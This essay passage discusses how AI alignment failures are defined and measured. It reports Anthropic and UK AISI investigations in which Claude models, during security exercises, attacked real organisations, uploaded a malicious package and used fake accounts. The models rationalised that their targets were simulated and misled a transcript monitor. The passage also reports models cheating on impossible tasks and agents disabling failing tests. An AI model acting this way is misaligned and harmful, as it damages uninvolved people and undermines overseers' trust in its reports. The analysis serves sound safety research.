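Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are now old models. In April, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. He was more confident about improvement in stopping early than in overselling, and he expected similar problems to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best-aligned model to date, still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, much like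 earlier models. That figure includes only cheating that graders recognise, and Greenblatt is most worried about work where they can't recognise it.

### A misconfigured test, or a misaligned model?

The other case involves security exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during such exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

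Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after the model's own target went offline.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. By Anthropic's account, the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and none of them pursued a goal of its own. Under Paul Christiano's definition, an aligned system can make honest mistakes about the world, and the models' belief sounds like such a mistake.

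The July account already contained evidence that doesn't fit this description well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security but also to two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. It added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and called the two problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic also conceded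 that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead described the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since the same outside partner had built all four tests. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, and tests properly isolated from it would probably have prevented all four incidents. But the lack of isolation doesn't explain why the models went on attacking what they found.

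In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened there either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted.

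METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents but doesn't appear to have published its findings. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document, an internal report from August, without the wider access that METR later negotiated.

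### What separates a biased belief from an ordinary mistake?

A model that has been misinformed should revise its estimates slowly. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that everything the model can reach is simulated. The model then encounters a sign that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 99 to 4, so the probability of a simulation is still about 96%. After five independent signs of this strength in total, the odds are 99 to 1,024, and the model should conclude that it is probably on the real internet.

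In practice, however, the signs aren't independent. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a model that suspects an elaborate simulation will expect many of them together, and a fifth detail adds little evidence against a simulation after the first four. This is the best defence of the July account. Investigators can't show that a belief is biased just by showing that the model held it for a long time.

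Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, without any context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether it was real in 27%.

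The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Still, the copies had been through the same training and usually gave the right answer, which makes two innocent explanations less likely. One is that Mythos 5 could not recognise a real system. The other is that it had learned to assume every system was simulated, which Anthropic considers possible because so many of the model's training environments are simulated.

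The prompt's false statement about internet access might account for the difference, since the copies hadn't read it, but the model's answers changed during the run even though the prompt stayed the same. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged this about 88% of the time. The rate then fell to about 15%, and later to nearly zero, although the evidence that the systems were real kept growing.

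That leaves at least two explanations. The model may have wanted, in some sense, to reach a conclusion that let it carry on. Or it may have tended to continue whatever it was already doing, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". When investigators inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped 40% of the time. That drop seems more like forgetting an instruction than self-deception.

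Momentum explains less well how the model responded when challenged. In one follow-up conversation, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't proceed against a real target and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. It had received no new evidence about the target, only a reminder that its estimate conflicted with its actions. In cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this kind of question by asserting that there was none 56% of the time. It stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

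AISI found a similar pattern in its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid and looked for them in models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so it was not evidence either way. Every invalid justification favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would probably have produced some bad arguments for the opposite view.

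Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using tools that turn it into words. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) carried some internal signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Did the belief make any difference?

If a false belief causes an action, weakening the belief should make the action less likely. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of each incident and observing how the model continued from that point.

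When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was real or might be from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that the repository looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The model behaved as though any remaining chance of a simulation made the upload permissible. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

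The other two models responded to different information.

| Model | What it said about its target | What changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The target was simulated | Unambiguous proof that it was real, or a very recent reminder of the scope |
| Internal research model | The target was simulated, after long deliberation and many tests | Inserting the statement "this is real" into its reasoning, or offering it a way to give up |
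| Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Notices that it had no permission |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to an honest mistake. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, because the model already believed it was. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. But the model almost never considered whether it had permission. When investigators asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

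The internal research model is harder to judge. In the original run it recognised a real company's name and stopped, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign. When investigators replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They also replayed the point where its target had gone offline, with the instructions changed to let it report a broken test without penalty, and it abandoned the task every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it. Both models seem to have continued partly because they had no approved way to stop.

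Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the AISI incident. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (Other software simulated all the results, so these replays harmed nobody.)

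Models other than Mythos 5 also showed this gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question, and for several models the gap was unclear when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

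This kind of gap doesn't prove that a model deceives itself. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model may not have formed a view about the victim that its motives could distort. It could answer the question correctly but never raised it, like the coding assistant that explained an ambiguous instruction only when asked. "Negligent" seems a better word than "biased" for those runs.

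### How often does it happen?

Anthropic tested how common the behaviour is by building simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks create similar pressure. In every harmful run the model also said that some part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Such a model might be safe elsewhere if it attacks only simulations, but it might also be the model that mistook the real internet for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

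The stated belief can mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half of them. Greenblatt similarly saw other AI systems accept bad work as good because of Opus's confident write-ups.

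### When is a false belief an excuse?

AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting the limits it has been given. Under that broad definition, the attacks were alignment failures regardless of what the models believed. The models' beliefs matter under Christiano's narrow definition, because a system that sincerely believes its target is a dummy could still be trying to do what its operators want.

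A sincere belief isn't enough to make an error an honest mistake, though. Suppose a foreman tells a demolition worker that a building is empty. The worker hears voices inside, decides that somebody must have left a radio on, and sets off the charges. The worker may have believed it was empty, but few people would call this an honest mistake, because checking was easy and being wrong could kill people.

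The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5, and it avoids the hardest question in the investigation, which is what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about this. Even if we accept the model's estimate of a 5% risk of hitting strangers, an assistant that cared about its operators' wishes would not publish malicious software at that risk for a practice exercise. The model had also written that a real attack would not be okay, so it was not ignorant of what its operators would want. Recklessness is therefore enough to count the incident as an alignment failure, whether or not the belief was biased.

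Bias matters more when a fair reading of the evidence would have led the model to stop, as may be true of the internal research model. Separate copies of that model judged that 66% of the evidence it had gathered pointed to the real internet, but in its own deliberations it read only 31% that way. Whether to call this misalignment depends on why it read the evidence differently. If the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish, the problem is what it tends to pursue, but if it merely gives too much weight to what it was told at the start, the problem looks more like poor reasoning.

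Training results slightly favour the former explanation. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These exercises teach a model to stop, but don't obviously teach it to recognise a real website. If a model reads evidence more fairly once it is willing to fail, its reluctance to fail was probably biasing how it read the evidence.

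A more direct test would reverse the incentive. Investigators could give a model the same mixed evidence in a task it is allowed to complete only if the systems are real, such as repairing a live website. The model would still call the systems simulated if it gives too much weight to its prompt, but would decide they are real if it believes whatever lets it continue.

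## What do broad and narrow definitions cost research?

Separating wrong goals from missing skills matters in practice mainly because a remedy for one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues this for agents that plan with a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a reward model, which scores them.

Suppose two coding agents of this kind have a program that fails its tests, and each must choose one of three plans. A plan that doesn't work is worth nothing. One agent's reward model matches the true value of each result. The other's is biased because it has learned to give too much weight to tests not failing.

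| Plan | True value if it works | Biased agent's score if it works | Chance of working, according to a poor world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the faulty function | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| Apply a partial fix | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Disable the failing tests | −10 | 15 | 20% |

With the poor world model, the accurate agent expects 3, 4 and −2 from the three plans, and the biased agent expects 3, 4 and 3. Both apply the partial fix, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. If their developers then improve both world models, and the agents learn that all three plans would certainly work, the accurate agent rewrites the function, and the true value of its work rises from 4 to 10. The biased agent disables the tests, and the true value of its work falls from 4 to −10.

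An engineer who called both agents "unreliable" would have given them the same upgrade. The biased agent needed a better reward model, which would not have helped the other agent.

The paper also describes a real agent that people trained by rating its attempts to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. More practice at moving the claw would not have solved this, but a second camera might have.

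The argument shows that added competence can do harm, but not that it usually does. It also applies less neatly to language models, because they have no separate reward model to repair and because training that improves their knowledge may also change what they pursue. Still, it gives a reason to ask whether a more capable system would be more or less prone to any given failure.

### When product improvement counts as alignment

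A broad definition of alignment makes that question easy to skip. In a forum discussion of how alignment differs from capabilities, one participant pointed out that programmers intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. GPT-4 also gave users what they wanted more often than GPT-3 did. The participant attributed this mainly to more computing power, so under a broad definition, adding computing power would count as alignment work.

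Another participant replied that chips and better training algorithms do not determine what a system will try to do. A company could profit from a very competent system that cared about nobody, for as long as it could control the system. This participant advised people who worry about catastrophe to avoid working on problems that companies will solve anyway.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the argument about planners, doubts that anyone can sort research into "alignment" and "capabilities" by its effects. Training on human feedback made language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings may also help developers make it more capable. Ngo thinks the two terms describe AI systems better than they describe research. He would define alignment research by its approach, as work that concentrates on worst-case behaviour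 and on understanding how models think. Much work on making assistants more helpful would then fall outside the definition, even if users were pleased with the result.

Ngo also thinks that comparing the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers is misleading, because most machine-learning research belongs to neither field. It improves performance in some narrow area and has little bearing on more general systems.

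Counts of papers have a similar problem. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, or about one in eight. They use "alignment" to mean the fine-tuning and feedback training that follow pre-training, and they complain that alignment research overlooks side effects such as sycophancy. Ozy Brennan, by contrast, treats sycophancy as a clear case of misalignment. The number of alignment papers is therefore a poor estimate of how much work goes into preventing wrong goals, though this doesn't show that any funder has used it that way.

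### Safety scores that rise with capability

There is better evidence that broad safety labels distort measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks simply follow their general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the direction in which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

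| Safety benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
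| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. A company could improve its scores on the top four just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the bottom three, as one would expect for some failures if the argument about planners is right. The trend in sycophancy was almost as strong in models without chat training (−0.66), so human raters' preferences can't fully explain it.

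Sometimes the scoring formula makes the difference. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

For a model that gives every answer the same confidence and is right a share p of the time, the refinement term is p(1 − p). A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence has no calibration error, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is just as well calibrated but has a worse (higher) score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across models, the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

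Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that verbal distinctions are a bad guide to research. They list the distinction between goal misgeneralisation and capability failures among dubious arguments, and call many such distinctions "distinctions without a difference". Their data don't establish this. They concede that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture any dangerous cases that would persist in more capable models, so those benchmarks can't show that such cases don't exist. They also use a verbal distinction themselves, suggesting that ETHICS differs from the sycophancy test because it measures moral knowledge rather than a behavioural tendency. Their advice to check such distinctions against data is sound.

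A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But that problem will then probably shrink without help from safety researchers, and people may mistake its decline for progress on other problems that are getting worse.

In one documented case of this misuse, Google DeepMind reported scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's creators included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers relabel capability work as safety work to win grants, and that anything a famous safety team publishes is automatically labeled safety work. Both claims are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't count cases of either.

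### Later tests of the labels

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Researchers who used accuracy as their measure of honesty would have wrongly concluded that honesty had improved too.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. In one comparison, the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether an AI model graded the answers than by whether the benchmarks shared a concept. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may be weak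 partly because a concept like bias has many aspects.

A wrong answer on the bias benchmark BBQ can have two causes that the score doesn't separate. In one example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong, but the passage doesn't include the answer. A model that answers "John" may be applying a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing what a text leaves out. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so better reasoning could be mistaken for less prejudice.

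Correlations from a few models can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. A model can also score well on the benchmark's main measure, F1, without judging the records. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that calls every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

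Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this). A single overall trend therefore can't describe both results. The models came from different companies and differed in more than knowledge, so the correlations don't show that knowledge caused the bad behaviour.

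### Different failures under one label

Studies that use "alignment failure" broadly don't always have these problems. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information from coding and database tasks to see whether agents would ask for it. They sorted the resulting failures into tool use, logic and alignment, which they called "capability dimensions". Alignment included both pursuing the wrong objective and making up information, while false beliefs that spoil an agent's reasoning went under logic.

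The alignment failures are a mixed group. GPT-5.4, asked for mentorship badges, searched for badges of any kind and didn't notice that it had changed the task. In another task, it relied on a database column that its instructions said did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that a task was impossible but submitted an empty result anyway. The search for badges could be an honest misreading, while Claude had explicit evidence that its answer was inadequate.

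The label does little harm here because Trinh and colleagues publish the subtypes, so a reader who prefers a narrower definition can regroup the failures. Their percentages for the database tasks imply that only 10 of 192 alignment failures were fabrications. In 118, the agent pursued the wrong objective, and in 58 it submitted work despite evidence that the work was wrong.

The broad label matters more in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, because the study is about remedies. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten "alignment failures" in small open models. They included deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, but also social bias and hallucination, which in this study means making claims that a provided source doesn't support. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for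 about half an hour, received the model's benchmark scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents tried to close the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

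This is good evidence that AI agents can find ways to reduce a failure once somebody has built benchmarks for it, but it does not cover failures that nobody has learned to measure, which may include the most dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on, so it does not show that an AI nearly matched Anthropic's whole alignment effort.

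The results also don't show which of the ten failures come from wrong goals. Chen and colleagues needed that distinction when they designed the study, and excluded cases where a model scored below 0.05 on a benchmark because a score that low "may reflect a capability the model lacks". But a small model that scores 0.4 on hallucination may still be misreading its sources, or it may understand them and embellish. Training could produce the same gain by improving its reading, curbing its embellishments or making it say less.

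The study's check on capabilities doesn't settle this either. It tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, but not reading. It could also miss sizeable losses. The best methods for addressing hallucination and four other failures lowered instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed, because those drops were within the margin of error.

The study's search procedure worked on all ten failures without anyone diagnosing their causes, which could be read as a defence of a broad definition. But the methods it found differed between failures. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while for power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some responses over others. This is only weak evidence that the failures need different remedies, because the agents largely followed the existing research on each. Chen and colleagues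 also warn that a remedy for lying under pressure may not stop a model from lying when told to, so even "deception" may be too broad a category for predicting whether a remedy will carry over.

### What a narrow definition can hide

Wei Dai objected that Paul Christiano's narrow definition relabelled urgent problems as mere problems of competence. If someone says alignment is the most urgent problem in AI, listeners may conclude that protecting people's values from manipulation is less urgent. Dai felt that even using the word in Christiano's sense meant tacitly accepting his priorities.

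Christiano conceded much of this. He had objected to the broad usage partly because it included problems he considered less urgent, but he said he shouldn't have written that. He thought it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and it wasn't obvious to him that alignment in his narrower sense mattered more than the problems it left out. He still wanted a separate word for that sense, because the problems seemed to him different in kind and he thought people should be able to compare their importance. The argument about planners still holds, because it concerns what will fix a failure, not how much the failure matters.

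Rohin Shah argued that some of the excluded problems could be solved without separate work, because a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values, and would avoid irreversible actions until they did. Dai replied that what counts as irreversible depends on those values. To someone who believed that preventing space colonisation mattered above all, resources spent on anything else would be an irreversible loss. If Dai is right, a system needs more than good motives to know which actions are safe while it waits, and calling the rest of what it needs "competence" makes a hard problem sound routine.

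Hägele and colleagues give another reason to look beyond wrong goals. After pre-training, a language model does not pursue one objective consistently over a long period, although fears about misalignment usually assume a system that does. Developers have to train the model both to pursue objectives at all and to pursue the right ones, and either kind of training could fail. The industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues predict would not be alignment failures under a strictly narrow definition, even if they hurt many people.

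Their experiments with repeated trials gave only limited evidence for this prediction. They also cite a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but these were only impressions. They predict accidents, but mainly recommend research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Accidents with no goal behind them would also call for safeguards such as backups, limits on what a system can do, and approval before it takes an irreversible step.

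There seems to be little research on harms from AI products already in use. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones in Strauss and colleagues' study dealt with high-stakes topics such as medical uses, misinformation and hallucination. But Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and outside researchers' lack of access to company data, not the definition of alignment. Their study contains no evidence that funders or laboratories turned down work on these problems because it wasn't "alignment", which would be needed to show that a narrow definition was responsible.

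## Do finer categories classify failures better?

If a broad definition of alignment covers too much and a narrow one leaves too much out, researchers could use more categories. An early proposal, Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), divides robustness, which is how well a system keeps working in unfamiliar situations. Engineers usually give robustness a single score based on how far performance drops, but Mikulik argued for two, one for the system's capabilities and one for its objective.

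An agent that gets stuck in a new maze and an agent that runs expertly to the wrong place can get the same bad score on a single scale, but two scales separate them. Using two scales also shows that more robustness isn't always better, since the hat-hunting drone is less dangerous if its aim fails too. But Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

Evan Hubinger, who had helped develop this idea, supplied more exact definitions a year later. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, distinguishes three properties:

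- An agent is *impact aligned* if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad or dangerous.
- It is *intent aligned* if perfect pursuit of its "behavioural objective" would be impact aligned. The behavioural objective is roughly the goal that an ideal observer would infer from unlimited data about what the agent does.
- It is *capability robust* if it pursues that objective well even in unfamiliar situations.

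An agent with both intent alignment and capability robustness should not act harmfully, so any harmful action must involve a failure of at least one of them.

A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* tested its definitions with the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. The researcher may be excellent at the job, and the reviewer could not say in what sense such a person lacks capability robustness. Either the researcher has it, and the definitions don't guarantee safety, or "capability robustness" has to include never being badly wrong about anything important, which is a lot to put in one category.

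### Can anyone measure the two axes?

The behavioural objective is also hard to infer. Suppose a robot drives into the same dead end whenever a certain door is shut. It may be trying to reach its charger and planning badly, or it may be planning perfectly and have the goal of being in the dead end then. Both explanations predict every move it makes. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* pointed out that an observer who assumes a poor planner is perfect will infer a goal the planner doesn't have. The commenter still thought that people can often tell incompetence from misalignment, for instance by experimenting with prompts or fine-tuning.

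Another commenter proposed a way to measure capability separately. Researchers would infer the goal behind a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, train a new system to pursue that goal equally well, and count the training steps it needed. The count would measure the original system's capability only if the researchers had inferred the right goal. If they wrongly inferred that a robot was trying to reach dead ends, for example, they might measure its skill at reaching them.

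More recent work compares many models rather than inferring their goals. *No More, No Less* (2026) placed both useful cues and irrelevant instructions in the material that agents worked on, and found that capability and "task alignment" were only weakly linked. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model tested but had comparatively low task alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability. Agents most often failed by doing too much, following the irrelevant instructions as well as the useful cues.

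*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) estimated that 43% of the difference in task alignment between models comes from capability on one set of tasks, and 50% on another. A component unrelated to capability explained a further 39% on both sets, though the evidence for it was weaker on the first.

These results support having two axes, but the second axis may not be the one Mikulik had in mind. An agent that obeys an irrelevant instruction may be bad at working out whose instructions to follow. That is also a skill, but ordinary capability scores may not measure it.

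### What did the system know?

Google DeepMind's scheme asks what the system knew. Rohin Shah, who had defended Paul Christiano's narrow definition, is the lead author of the paper that sets it out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks of advanced AI into four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
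- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one of them would not have prevented it.

The areas are meant to group failures by remedy. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should prevent most mistakes. To address misalignment, developers need better oversight as well as security that treats the AI as an untrusted insider.

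The paper gives "know" an unusually wide meaning. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and so one that is present in the system or its training. To "know" a factor, the system doesn't have to be able to state it, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activity) to find it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the surroundings. For example, if an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the paper counts this as a mistake.

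By this standard, a loan-scoring program that is biased against minority applicants is misaligned, although nobody would say it believes anything. The same is true of a trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its fraud was legitimate. Investigators don't have to ask what a drone believes, because the hat rule's presence in its weights is enough to classify it as misaligned.

But the definition is very broad. If a model multiplies wrongly because its weights contain a faulty method, the reason for the failure is also present in the model, so the definition, read literally, makes any resulting harm a case of misalignment. The same problem affects one of the paper's own examples of a mistake, in which an AI took a sarcastic remark seriously and advised adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. Nothing about the user's surroundings caused that error, and a failure to recognise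 sarcasm seems to belong to the system. The distinction works badly when the AI lacks a skill, but it works well when the AI lacks information, as in another of the paper's examples, where an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues say their areas overlap and don't cover everything. They chose the word "knowingly" partly for simplicity, but a reader who took the word in its everyday sense would misapply the scheme.

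### Sorting by how bad things could get

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. Its reliability section covers hallucination, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs and misuse of tools. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The section on loss of control describes misalignment as something that makes it more likely.

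The two sections therefore differ mainly in how severe the outcome could be, and the same cause can appear in both. The report treats false information as a reliability problem when a model hallucinates, but also lists it among the things a misaligned system might produce. It classifies an image classifier's failure when the background changes as a reliability problem, but the CoinRun agent's failure when the coin moved as misalignment, although both involve unfamiliar inputs. This arrangement probably suits policymakers, who need to know which harms to prepare for, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding what to repair.

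Hubinger, DeepMind and the international report agree on two sources of misalignment: training that rewards the wrong thing, and training that rewards the right thing but is consistent with more than one goal.

| Scheme | Training rewards the wrong thing | Training leaves the goal open |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Outer alignment failure | Objective robustness failure |
| Shah, Irpan and colleagues | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
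| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Goal misspecification | Goal misgeneralisation |

A sycophantic model whose raters preferred flattery belongs in the middle column, and the CoinRun agent belongs on the right. This division seems more useful than the outer boundaries, on which the schemes disagree, because someone with access to the training data and rewards can often check it without deciding what the system believes. It also suggests how to fix each failure. The sycophantic model needs different ratings, and the CoinRun agent needed some training levels with the coin elsewhere. However, the two sources of failure can combine. DeepMind's paper cites models that learned small tricks such as flattery in training and then occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward.

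### Six problems or sixteen behaviours

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, argues that the word "alignment" itself misleads, because it suggests that there is one Alignment Problem. Different people use the name for at least six:

1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own
2. making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
3. making AI good at solving problems as specified
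4. making sure that AI strengthens human agency instead of eroding it
5. getting advanced agents to learn what humans value
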